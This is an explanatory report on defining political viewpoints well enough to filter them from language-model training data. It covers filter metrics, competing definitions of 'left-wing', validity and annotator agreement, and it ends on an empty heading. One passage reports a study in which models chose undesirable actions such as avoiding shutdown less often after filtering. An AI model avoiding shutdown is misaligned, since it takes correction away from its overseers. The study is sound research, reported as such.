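# Defining political viewpoints for filtering language-model training data

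## What does it mean to filter a viewpoint out of training data?

Filtering a viewpoint out of training data means finding the documents that express it and deleting them before training begins. A document is a single unit, such as a web page or an article, that the filter either keeps or removes. Together, the documents form the pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that developers collect mostly from the public web. A large language model is a program that learns from this corpus to produce text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, a set of later stages that use far less data, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

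Developers already filter training data by content, usually to reduce harm. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models for methods meant to keep hateful or otherwise harmful text out of the training data. They sorted these methods into eight kinds, including blocklists of websites, lists of offensive words and classifiers that score text for toxicity.

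The most prominent recent political complaints come from the American right. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), a fact sheet on an executive order about which models federal agencies may buy, justifies the order by citing biased outputs that put ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy. In June 2025, Elon Musk announced a plan to rewrite the corpus and retrain Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, on the result, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025). Axios also describes a case from the other side of American politics, in which Google's and Meta's image generators produced Black founding fathers and racially diverse Nazis when the companies appeared to be correcting for a lack of diversity in the training images. Chinese regulators have their own political rules for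 what a corpus may contain.

### How developers build a corpus

Most recipes for preparing training data share the same steps, though the order varies. A developer takes copies of web pages from a crawl, extracts the main text, discards junk and duplicates, and decides how much of each kind of text to train on. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its data as well as its models, so its report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually full count for each step.

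The Olmo team began with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and stripped out the page code and menus, which left 252.6 billion documents. Simple rules then cut the collection by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion. The rules dropped pages from a blocklist of spam and pornographic sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated lines, and pages without English text. Next, the team removed exact copies, which made up 67% of what remained, and near-copies, which made up 23% of the rest. After a last pass that cut repeated passages inside documents, the team had 9.7 billion documents.

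A program then assigned each document to one of 24 topics, including "Politics", and scored its quality by how closely it resembled texts that the team had chosen as good examples. Finally, the team trained many tiny models on different proportions of the topics and used the proportions that did best on tests to set the final mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.) Science, mathematics and software made up a far larger share of this mix than of the web. Nobody applied a political criterion at this step, but a larger share for science leaves a smaller share for everything else combined, so a developer can change how much political text a model trains on without considering politics.

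Other teams order the steps differently. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) removes exact duplicates first, which cuts 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies a website blocklist, which leaves 39.1 billion. Whatever the order, filtering routinely removes most of the text. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used research corpus, keeps 2.1% of the text in its original pool, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). A political filter would add one more deletion, but it would select pages by their subject or argument, whereas the rules above mostly check whether a page is readable, original and in English.

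Content filters usually run after extraction and before mixing. In *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model that screens for "policy-prohibited data" runs after the website and language filters and before deduplication. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists sexual material and unneeded personal data as targets, with detectors for "individual harms" planned for later. Outsiders can seldom check such filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers now tend to withhold their filtering scripts, and that the reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2 mention no filtering strategy for harmful text.

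### How to tell whether a filter works

A typical content filter gives each document a score and deletes those whose score exceeds a threshold. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built one to remove biology that might help someone make a weapon. They first checked each document against a list of technical terms. More than nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in the corpus without further review. The rest went to a classifier, a small model that the team had trained on 198,184 labelled examples. It estimated the probability that a document contained the unwanted material, and the filter removed documents that scored above the threshold. The team used the word list because looking up words takes less computation than running a classifier over a whole corpus.

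Suppose a developer wants to remove documents arguing that the country should admit fewer immigrants, and tests a filter on 100 documents, 10 of which make that argument. The base rate is the share of all documents that meet the criterion, here 10%. With the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags 12 documents, of which 8 make the argument and 4 do not. Precision is the share of flagged documents that meet the criterion, here 8 out of 12. Recall is the share of documents meeting the criterion that the filter flags, here 8 out of 10. The false positive rate is the share of the other documents that the filter flags, here 4 out of 90. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches all 10 but also flags more documents that don't make the argument.

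| Threshold | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 8 | 67% | 80% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | 25 | 10 | 40% | 100% | 16.7% |

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports the same tradeoff in experiments that varied the threshold of a filter that works on single tokens. The most aggressive settings removed nearly all of the unwanted text but also most of the text the researchers wanted to keep, and the models became worse at predicting that second kind of text. The researchers still thought the tradeoff was worth making for larger models.

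A filter's precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of documents that express the viewpoint. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled 473,837 documents from the Olmo 3 corpus and classified 3.84% as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning. Their classifier makes errors, but the figures suggest the order of magnitude, and documents that take a particular stance on one policy are probably rarer still. Suppose 1% of documents argue for fewer immigrants, and the filter has the recall and false positive rate in the first row of the table. Among 10,000 documents, 100 make the argument and the filter finds 80 of them, but it also flags 440 of the other 9,900. Precision falls from 67% to 15%, although the filter's recall and false positive rate are unchanged. At the same rates, the filter would wrongly delete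 more than 400 million of the 9.7 billion web documents in the Olmo pool.

Precision this low occurs in practice. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a safety classifier that marked 4.7% of documents as harmful. When the researchers audited 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, they confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% to be benign. The typical mistakes were website registration records, chemical safety data sheets and source code. The audit covered only flagged documents, so it could not measure how much the classifier had missed. The mistakes did little harm in that project because it kept each flagged document in the corpus and added a short commentary, whereas a filter that deletes flagged documents would have removed the benign ones too.

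### Topic, stance, knowledge and disposition

The filter in the immigration example targeted a stance, meaning support for or opposition to one stated policy. A filter could also target a topic or a body of knowledge. The person who asked for the filter may instead have wanted to change how the finished model answers.

A topic is what a document is about. A filter for the topic of immigration would remove visa statistics, a history of Ellis Island, a speech in favour of closing the border and a speech in favour of opening it. Topic filters are the easiest to build because some corpora already have topic labels. The Olmo team, for example, could drop its "Politics" category. This would remove both socialist and conservative essays, along with pages that explain how a bill becomes law, but it would keep an essay on abortion that the labelling program had put in a medical category.

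Filtering by stance requires someone to read each document and identify the position it argues for. Ceron and colleagues had two people label 200 documents as supporting, rejecting or neutral towards eight policies, among them restrictive migration and expanded social welfare. Stance is narrower than political leaning, a document's overall position on a left–right scale, because one article can favour both fewer immigrants and a larger welfare state. Stance is also hard to separate from plain information. Ceron and colleagues give the example of a text describing a country's tax system, which reads as neutral but becomes political if its focus shifts very slightly towards the system's inefficiencies.

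Knowledge means the facts a model could learn, such as what a party's programme promises, and these appear in documents of every stance. Hostile and admiring editorials about a Green party's manifesto both have to describe it, so a filter that removed only the admiring ones would leave the model well able to summarise it. To keep the model ignorant of the manifesto, a developer would also have to delete the hostile editorials, the encyclopedia entry and the manifesto itself. Even that might not be enough, since O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use biology missing from the training data when someone supplied it in the prompt.

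A disposition is a tendency of the trained model, such as usually answering yes, or usually answering no, when a user asks whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. No document contains this tendency, so researchers find it by asking the model questions.

Political requests are usually about a model's dispositions. The American executive order calls on agencies to buy models that do not, in the White House's words, "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas", so whether a model qualifies depends on its output. xAI and its supporters have argued in the same terms. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* supports the claim with a handful of answers, such as Grok's "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, compared with a "yes" from two rival chatbots. Someone on the left who objected to that "No" would be making the same kind of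 request. A corpus filter can only remove documents, whether by topic, by stance or by the knowledge in them, and the developer has to hope that the model's answers change as a result.

A filter that works mainly by topic can change a model's dispositions. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained one model on ordinary web text and another on a filtered version of the same corpus. A blocklist, which flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, removed most discussion of artificial intelligence, and a second stage targeted unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines. Both models were given scenarios with two possible actions, one of them undesirable, such as avoiding shutdown. On one set of questions, the ordinary model chose the undesirable action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On a second set, the figures were 40% and 22%.

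O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the corpus, but poorly against propensities such as toxicity or adherence to a set of principles, which a model can display without any particular knowledge. Tice and colleagues' result counts against a strict version of that view. Still, a political slant looks more like a propensity than like knowledge of virology, and neither team studied party politics, so it remains an open question how well filtering works on political text.

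### What a criterion has to do

Before filtering can start, someone has to write a filter criterion, a rule that different people or programs can use to decide whether to remove a document. Two people who disagree about politics should be able to use a political criterion to sort the same documents the same way, even if only one of them wants the documents removed. "Argues that the country should admit fewer immigrants" and "argues that the state should raise the minimum wage" come fairly close to meeting this standard. "Woke" and "far-right talking points" do not, because readers settle the doubtful cases by their own politics.

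O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that such boundaries usually leave grey areas. They avoided the problem by using an existing set of biology questions, written by specialists, to define the knowledge they wanted to keep out of their models. It is hard to imagine a similar test for left-wing or right-wing opinion that both sides would accept.

A filter's measured precision and recall depend on the criterion for what counts as the viewpoint. In the example of 100 documents, ten argued for fewer immigrants, and the filter at the higher threshold flagged eight of those and four others. Suppose a conservative reader made that count of ten, while a progressive reader counts sixteen by adding six news reports about crimes by immigrants, which the progressive considers disguised arguments. If the four other flagged documents are among those six reports, the filter has 67% precision and 80% recall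 by the conservative's count, but 100% precision and 75% recall by the progressive's. Without an agreed criterion for whether crime reports count, the developer cannot say which figures are right.

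## Why is "left-wing views" not yet a usable criterion?

The two readers who counted the immigration documents differently at least agreed on which policy they were looking for. An instruction to remove "left-wing views" or "right-wing views" doesn't specify a policy, so whoever carries it out must first choose among several reasonable definitions, which select different documents.

### Six documents under four definitions

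Suppose an American developer wants to remove left-wing views from a corpus that contains these six invented documents:

- A union history. A retired machinist, a registered Republican, tells the story of a 1937 strike at the local plant. The text is full of "solidarity" and "the working class" but takes no position on any current policy.
- A climate report. Government scientists state that human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950. They recommend nothing, and the report does not mention their party membership.
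- A case for open borders. A member of the Libertarian Party argues that the state should let anyone come to work and should also abolish the minimum wage.
- An essay on Marx. A Republican professor quotes Marx at length on exploitation and the class struggle in order to refute him, then defends low taxes.
- A satire. A Democratic comedian writes as a billionaire begging Congress to spare "job creators" a tax on their third yacht.
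- A centrist column. A Democratic mayor proposes a slightly higher minimum wage and tighter border controls.

The developer could define "left-wing views" by the author's party and remove anything written by a member of the Democratic Party or of a party to its left. A definition based on stance would remove any document that argues for at least one of four policies: a higher minimum wage, fewer limits on immigration, stricter limits on carbon emissions and higher taxes on the rich. A definition based on vocabulary would remove any document with two or more terms from a list such as "working class", "solidarity", "exploitation", "class struggle" and "wealthy elite". A definition based on perception would remove any document that most readers call left-wing.

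| Document | Author's party | Stance | Vocabulary | Readers' perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union history | Keep | Keep | Remove | Readers split |
| Climate report | Cannot tell | Keep | Keep | Readers split |
| Case for open borders | Keep | Remove | Keep | Readers split |
| Essay on Marx | Keep | Keep | Remove | Keep |
| Satire | Remove | Remove, if read as a joke | Keep | Remove |
| Centrist column | Remove | Remove | Keep | Keep |

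The definitions give conflicting results for every document, and the vocabulary definition removes none of the documents that the party and stance definitions remove. A small change of wording can also change the results. If the stance definition required more left-wing than right-wing positions, instead of at least one left-wing position, it would keep both the case for open borders and the centrist column, since each contains one position from each side. These documents are deliberately difficult cases. The stance, vocabulary and perception definitions would keep an ordinary recipe or football report, but the party definition would remove even a recipe if a Democrat had written it.

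Researchers who label political text often mix such definitions. Ceron and colleagues prompted their classifier to weigh a document's vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax", "pro-life" or "pro-choice"), its agreement with party positions, and its choice of what to cover or leave out. Their prompt has no rule for documents whose vocabulary and argument lean in opposite directions. Mixing criteria this way may be good enough for surveying a corpus, but it is a poor basis for deletion because nobody can tell afterwards which criterion led to a given page being removed.

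### A word that people go on disputing

Some disagreements end once people know the facts. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) gives the example of two people who argue over whether a painter used oils or tempera, and who both know what would settle it. If they argue instead over whether the picture is a work of art, they may agree on every fact about the canvas and still disagree. The philosopher Gallie called art an essentially contested concept, meaning one whose users will dispute its proper use endlessly and with respectable arguments. His other examples included democracy and social justice.

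Gallie explained the pattern with an imaginary sport, a kind of skittles with no points or judges, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team prizes speed, another direction, another spin. Every good bowl needs some of each, so supporters can rank the same performances differently without misunderstanding the game. Gallie drew several conditions from this. People must use the concept to express approval of an achievement. The achievement must have several parts that people can rank in different orders, and what counts as the achievement must be able to change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the concept. To exclude cases where people merely use one word for two unrelated things, Gallie added that all sides must look back to a shared model, and that their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what that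 model achieved.

"Left-wing" meets these conditions only in part. Gallie's concepts express approval, whereas "left-wing" is a compliment to some people, an insult to others and a plain description in much of political science. But many people explain the word using concepts on Gallie's list. In *Is the left-right scale a valid measure of ideology?*, Bauer, Barberá and colleagues analysed a 2008 survey of 3,469 people in Germany. Interviewers asked respondents to place themselves on a left–right scale and then to say what they associated with "left" and "right". The researchers used a computer model to sort the answers about "left" into four groups of similar size: parties, ideologies such as communism, values such as equality and social justice, and policies such as redistribution. For "right", the groups were parties, ideologies, xenophobia and right-wing extremists. About 27% of respondents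 gave no meaning for "left", and 24% gave none for "right".

People who associated "left" with values placed themselves further left (4.06 on average, where 0 is the far left and 10 the far right) than people who associated it with parties (5.38). The meaning people give the word may affect where they place themselves, or people already on the left may have more favorable associations with it. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these explanations with their data. Either way, the variety of meanings is a problem for the perception definition, because two readers can understand a document identically and still disagree about whether to call it left-wing.

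Gallie also held that one proper use of a contested concept does not reliably predict the next. A list of left-wing positions written this year will go out of date as new issues arise, and people will disagree about how to update it.

### Positions that come apart

A single label would still be useful if left-wing positions reliably came together. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) uses "constraint" to mean how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. For example, an observer would expect someone who opposes expanding Social Security to also oppose steeply progressive taxes and nationalised industry. Converse argued that such predictions work fairly well for politicians but badly for most voters. Americans who favoured more government welfare services tended to be keener on cutting taxes. One man called himself a strong socialist because he thought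 socialists stood up for working people against the rich, but he also said that private business should run electric power and housing.

Converse classed about 2.5% of Americans interviewed in 1956 as "ideologues", who judged parties and candidates by an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative. When interviewers asked the same people in 1960 to explain the difference between "liberal" and "conservative", 37% could not, and 17% explained it in broad philosophical terms. Many of the rest thought it was about whether the government spends or saves money. Understanding rose with education, and Americans now spend longer in school, so a repeat of the study might produce different figures.

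Newer evidence from other countries also counts against a single bundle. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, used surveys from 99 nations and found that culturally right-wing attitudes correlated negatively with economically right-wing attitudes more often than positively. Where the correlation is negative, people who want to protect traditional morality are somewhat more likely than others to want the state to redistribute income. The review *How different are cultural and economic ideology?* (2020) describes the two as often moderately and sometimes strongly correlated, but also reports that the strength and direction of the correlation vary across countries and individuals. So a document's economic position is some evidence about its cultural position in some places, and a developer would have to know which ones.

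When Ceron and colleagues converted stances into leanings, they included foreign policy, counting support for international cooperation, trade and alliances as left. They counted support for free markets and deregulation as right. An essay praising free trade could therefore score on both sides, while a communist pamphlet against NATO would score as right-wing on foreign policy. The libertarian's essay would also score on both sides, as left for its view of borders and right for its view of the minimum wage. The researchers tested their leaning classifier with these labels only on documents whose stances all pointed the same way, so the results are little evidence of how it handles essays like the libertarian's. A developer who deletes that essay for its argument about borders also deletes an argument against the minimum wage.

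Ceron and colleagues' list counts support for a "liberal society" as left and support for a "liberal economic policy" as right. The bundle also changes with place and time. Bauer and colleagues found that East Germans were more likely than West Germans to associate "left" with values, and "right" with xenophobia or extremists. *The limits of ideological globalization* reports that people's positions on issues generally predict their place on the left half of the scale better than on the right half, but that the reverse is true in East Asia. Converse's example of change over time was the American temperance movement, which campaigned against alcohol. By 1964 it seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but some eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left. A pretraining corpus mixes text from many countries and periods, so a developer would have to decide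 whether to judge a temperance tract from the 1880s by the politics of its own time or by today's.

Converse thought that opinions cluster mainly for social reasons. A small number of people assemble positions into packages, and others learn which positions go together, often without learning why. Political elites' opinions do line up at any one time, but in a study by Coppock and Green (2022), when one of those opinions changed, the others did not change with it. A further experiment suggested that elites may hold consistent positions partly because people criticize them for inconsistent ones. If social habit, rather than logic, is mainly what holds the left-wing package together, a developer cannot derive every position from an underlying principle and can only list the positions as they stand in one country at one time.

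### From the concept to a measurement

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) use the social-science terms "construct" for an abstract idea and "operationalisation" for the procedure used to measure it. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is one way to operationalise it, though income alone would misplace a wealthy artist who earns little. Political ideology is another of their constructs. Nobody can observe it directly, so the developer's four definitions are ways of inferring it from something observable.

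Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a matter of degree and break it into separate questions that a developer could ask about any political criterion. One question is whether the measurement covers the whole concept and nothing outside it (content validity). Using the author's party as the criterion fails badly here because it ignores what the document argues, and a list of four domestic policies leaves out foreign policy. Another question is whether the measurement picks up something else by mistake (discriminant validity). The vocabulary definition does this with the union history because it counts the subject of labour as an opinion about labour.

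A developer can also check whether different measurements of the same concept agree (convergent validity). The four definitions don't, at least on the six documents. Agreement would not prove validity, though, because two measurements can share a flaw. Jacobs and Wallach's example is a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend by treating arrests as if they were crimes. It would probably agree with other scores built on arrests, and all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Likewise, a political classifier trained on word lists would agree with the word lists. The problem remains when a language model replaces human readers, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to models that researchers use as judges of text.

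Jacobs and Wallach also separate disagreements about how to measure an agreed concept from disagreements about what the concept should mean. The reoffending score COMPAS caused a public dispute of the second kind. Critics called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker called it fair because a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Mathematicians then showed that no such score can satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this seemingly technical dispute was about which values to uphold.

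Whether the libertarian's essay is left-wing is the same kind of dispute. Both sides can agree on what the essay argues, so a more accurate classifier would not settle the dispute. Some research traditions require a single agreed meaning before anyone measures a concept. Jacobs and Wallach require only that researchers state which meaning they have chosen, because researchers often need to measure contested concepts anyway. By that standard, "left-wing documents" is not yet an acceptable criterion because it does not state a meaning. "Documents that argue for a higher minimum wage" is acceptable, even though many people would deny that it captures the left.

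### Reports, quotations, jokes and the centre

Even with a clear list of stances, some documents are hard to classify because a text can describe a view without endorsing it. The union history may report that the strikers demanded a shorter week. If it adds that the company had grown rich by refusing one, it begins to favour the strikers. Ceron and colleagues' instructions for labelling stances offer a workable test. A text supports or opposes a policy only if its position is explicit or "strongly and unambiguously implied", and merely discussing a related topic does not count. Under that test, the plain report stays in the training data, but someone must judge whether the sentence about the company's wealth implies a position strongly enough to count.

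Quotation raises a similar difficulty. The essay on Marx might contain more of Marx's words than the professor's own, and a filter that scored only its opening pages would classify it as socialist. Under the stance instructions, a text is judged by its overall thrust, which gives the right result for the essay as long as someone reads to the end. A careless filter would remove criticism of the left along with left-wing texts, which its sponsors would probably regret. Someone filtering out white nationalism could likewise delete an anti-racist group's annotated collection of white nationalist speeches.

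In satire, the literal stance is the opposite of the intended one. Read literally, the comedian's piece opposes a tax on the rich, and only a reader who gets the joke would count it as support for one. A conservative humorist's mock memo from a university diversity office would also mean the opposite of what it says. The best clue to the intended stance is often the name of the author or publication, which a developer may already have removed along with the page's menus.

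Centrist writing presents a different problem, because the author holds a position that neither "left" nor "right" describes. Ceron and colleagues accept that centrism is an ideology, but they group centrist and non-political documents in a "neutral" class because even experts struggle to separate the two consistently. This mattered little for their purpose, which was to compare left with right. But a developer who deleted everything labelled left or right would keep the mayor's column and might call the result neutral, even though centrist arguments would make up a larger share of the political text than before.

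### When one side disputes a fact

The climate report is the hardest of the six to classify. It recommends no policy and its central statement is accurate, yet some readers would call it left-wing because politicians on the right dispute it.

One response is that much of what people call left-wing bias is accurate description. In *The Road to MechaHitler*, the economist Paul Krugman asked Google two questions. According to the AI summaries it returned, climate change is real and mostly human-caused, and tax cuts rarely, if ever, pay for themselves. Krugman argues that language models usually summarise informed opinion on such subjects fairly well, and that the answers look left-wing only because Republicans have taken positions against the evidence. On this view, a filter that moved the answers to the right would make them less accurate.

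The opposing response is that the sources are skewed. Krugman quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who said that calling AI a left-leaning or communist technology overstates things but contains "a fundamental element of truth". Someone who agrees with Vance could argue as follows. Journalists and academics write much of the text that models treat as authoritative. If most of them lean left, they will tend to study questions that interest the left, stress findings that suit it and adopt its vocabulary. A model that summarises their work will then present those choices as the consensus, even if no sentence is false.

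Ceron and colleagues provide some evidence for the first step of that argument. They used human ratings of articles from the 94 most-visited American news outlets of 2019 to class 74 outlets as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. But an outlet counted as left-leaning if it had more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones, and 2,659 of the 4,434 rated articles fell in the neutral range. The figures also cover news outlets, not scientific agencies, and an outlet's leaning does not show that its factual claims are wrong.

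Krugman's argument is persuasive about particular claims backed by strong evidence, such as the human cause of recent warming. A developer who deletes the climate report as a left-wing view is deleting an accurate description of the world. The same would be true of a developer who removed economists' findings that rent control tends to shrink the supply of rented homes because tenants' groups on the left dispute those findings. The argument about skewed sources has more force when it concerns which stories a source publishes. One website could report only crimes by immigrants, and another only police violence. Each would give readers a slanted picture even if every article was accurate.

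The first argument can be addressed by designing a document filter to target recommendations and leave statements of fact alone. The criterion "argues for stricter limits on emissions", for example, covers an activist's leaflet but not the climate report. No comparable fix exists for the second argument, because the slant of either website lies in the collection as a whole, and a filter that checks one page at a time would not flag any of them.

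### What left–right scales can support

Political scientists might reply that they routinely measure left and right, and that the measurements work. According to GESIS, a German social-science institute, the European Social Survey and the European Commission's Eurobarometer have both asked people to place themselves on a left–right scale, and the German survey that Bauer and colleagues used has done so in every round but one since 1980. *A Common Left-Right Scale for Voters and Parties in Europe* concedes that the concrete meaning of the terms may differ across countries and time, but notes that researchers still treat the scale as a valid approximation of the main political conflicts. Ceron and colleagues defend their use of it on similar grounds. Even Converse thought that an informed person who heard a bill called "conservative" could tell who had probably proposed it, who would resist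 it and what its chances were.

These are good reasons to use the scale for describing groups, such as a country's voters, a party's programme or a whole corpus. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of measuring one person's height repeatedly. If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average gets closer to the true height with more measurements. Suppose a program scores documents from −1 (left) to 1 (right), with a typical random error of 0.5. Over 10,000 documents, the typical error of the average is 0.5 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.005, which is small enough to compare corpora. But a single document that scores −0.2 still has a typical error of 0.5, so its true position could easily be on either side of zero.

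Averaging does not remove errors that run in one direction. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which men exaggerated their height more often and by more than women did, so an average of the profiles would overstate the difference between the sexes. A program that treated the language of labour history as a sign of left-wing opinion would similarly and consistently overstate how left-wing union histories are, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

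A left–right score can reasonably support a claim that one corpus leans further left than another, or help a developer choose which documents people should read before deciding what to remove. But when the score is used to delete documents, its errors don't cancel out. If a filter wrongly removes 10,000 union histories and wrongly keeps 10,000 socialist pamphlets, its estimate of how much of the corpus is left-wing is still correct, but the training data lacks the histories and includes the pamphlets.

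## How well do people agree when they label political text?

A developer who worries about wrongly deleting union histories could hire people to read each document and decide whether to remove it. Political scientists have labelled texts by hand for decades. They usually start with a codebook, a manual that defines every label and gives rules for doubtful cases. They also usually train the labellers on practice texts. At least two people then label the same material separately (double coding). If their labels differ, someone chooses the final one (adjudication).

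Ceron and colleagues tested their classifiers on two sets of labels. For the news articles, two experts with postgraduate degrees placed each article on a seven-point scale from very left to very right, and an undergraduate settled their disagreements. For STANCEPOL, a set of 200 corpus documents labelled by stance on eight policies, the annotators were a master's student and one of the paper's authors. The annotator with more experience in political science settled their disagreements, which is sensible in a small project but means that no third person decided the disputed cases.

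*Day 3* (Benoit, 2011), a set of lecture slides on content analysis, distinguishes three ways to check labels. The same person can label the texts again, different people can label the same texts, or someone can compare the labels with a standard that researchers accept as correct. Consistency alone doesn't show that labels are correct, since a labeller who marked every sentence as praise for economic growth would be perfectly consistent.

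### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of documents that two people label the same way. Some of that agreement would occur even if they labelled at random, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of documents on which the two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label at the same rate as before. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

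Benoit gives an example in which two people label ten articles yes or no. Labeller A says yes to two and labeller B says yes to four. They both say yes to one article and both say no to five, so they agree on six out of ten, and pₒ is 0.6. By chance, both would say yes 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of the time and both would say no 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, so pₑ is 0.56. Kappa is (0.6 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.09, which means their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

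The correction matters most for rare labels, such as the ones used in a political filter. Two people who each flagged a random 1% of documents would agree on 98% of them, but their kappa would be 0. Real labellers have much higher kappas. In *HebID* (2025), two researchers labelled the identities expressed in Hebrew political sentences. They agreed on 94.1% of sentences for "leftist" (kappa 0.76) and 94.4% for "rightist" (kappa 0.79).

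### Agreement on eight policies

The two STANCEPOL annotators reached an average kappa of 0.655, about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement, but agreement varied widely by policy.

| Policy | What the definition covers | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | Climate action, green energy, regulation of emissions | 0.887 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Immigration limits, border control, deportation | 0.801 |
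| Liberal economic policy | Free markets, deregulation, privatisation, competition | 0.696 |
| Law and order | Policing, criminal justice, public safety, surveillance | 0.658 |
| Expanded social welfare | Public healthcare, unemployment insurance, pensions, benefits | 0.623 |
| Liberal society | Civil rights, minority protections, gender equality, LGBTQ+ rights | 0.552 |
| Open foreign policy | International cooperation, trade, alliances, global institutions | 0.539 |
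| Restrictive financial policy | Budget cuts, fiscal conservatism, debt reduction, spending restraint | 0.483 |

Small differences in this table mean little, because most documents were neutral on any given policy. On the policy with the fewest clear positions, the final labels were 11 in support, 15 opposed and 174 neutral. If both annotators used the labels in about those proportions, disagreement on one more document would lower kappa by about 0.02. One document could therefore account for the difference between "liberal society" and "open foreign policy", while about twenty would be needed to account for the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

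The definitions suggest why some policies are easier to label consistently. A writer who supports one part of environmental protection usually supports the others, and someone who wants climate action will seldom oppose green energy. This is less true of restrictive financial policy. An editorial that calls for higher taxes to pay off the national debt supports debt reduction but not spending restraint, so an annotator has to decide which counts for more. Budget stories also often report figures without saying what anyone should do about them. Breadth cannot fully explain the difference, though, because "liberal economic policy" covers at least as much ground and had considerably higher agreement.

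Labellers also find it hard to agree on whether a text takes a position at all. For *Framing Migration* (2025), two of the authors labelled excerpts from British parliamentary debates as showing solidarity with migrants, opposing it, mixing the two or doing neither. Their kappa was 0.42 on all four labels but 0.69 when the comparison covered only solidarity and its opposite. They usually agreed on which side a speaker was on once they agreed that the speaker had taken one. A developer who wants to remove arguments for fewer immigrants has to make the harder distinction, because the filter must separate those arguments from ordinary reports about migration. It would confuse them with arguments for more immigration much less often.

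The STANCEPOL documents were also unusually political. Ceron and colleagues drew them from text that a program had matched by meaning to statements about the eight policies, and 145 of the 200 (72.5%) ended up with a consistent left or right leaning, compared with about 6% of the corpus sample. The kappas therefore measure agreement on documents likely to need a decision, not how often a tired labeller would miss the rare political page among thousands of recipes and product listings.

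### Experts and party manifestos

The largest test of expert labelling in political science comes from the Manifesto Project, which has analysed nearly 4,000 election manifestos from more than 50 countries. According to *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016), a single expert assigns each sentence to one of 56 categories. Researchers then compute a left–right score, which is roughly the percentage of the text in right-wing categories minus the percentage in left-wing ones.

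Nearly every manifesto has only one coder, so the published data cannot show how often a second coder would have disagreed. In *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012) asked trained coders to label sample manifestos from the project. They compared the coders with each other and with the project's "gold standard" labels, then estimated how often coders confused one category with another and how this affected the left–right score. They concluded that misclassification was "a serious and systemic problem" and that the project should greatly simplify its categories.

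Benoit's slides report early results from these tests, in which 17 coders labelled a British manifesto and 12 labelled one from New Zealand. In one comparison, the gold standard gave a left–right score of 25.2, clearly on the right, while the median score from the test coders was 5.96, close to the centre. The gap shows that a text's score can depend heavily on who codes it, but it doesn't prove that the test coders were wrong, because the gold standard was also one person's work.

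The New Zealand manifesto describes people without jobs as a waste of productive effort, endorses full employment, and rejects unemployment as a tool of economic management. The official answers put the first statement under productivity, the second under economic goals and the third under support for labour groups. A careful reader could defend a different choice for each. The test coders also had the advantage of text already divided into statements. When coders in another test divided the text themselves, the number of statements they found had a standard deviation of 19.

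Benoit, Conway and colleagues tried a simpler scheme on 18,263 sentences from British manifestos. Readers decided whether a sentence concerned economic policy, social policy or neither, then placed it on a five-point scale. Untrained online workers produced estimates of party positions comparable to those from political scientists. But these estimates are averages over many sentences and readers, so they are little help in deciding whether to delete one page. The method also depends on the workers having no shared bias.

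### Party names and the labeller's own politics

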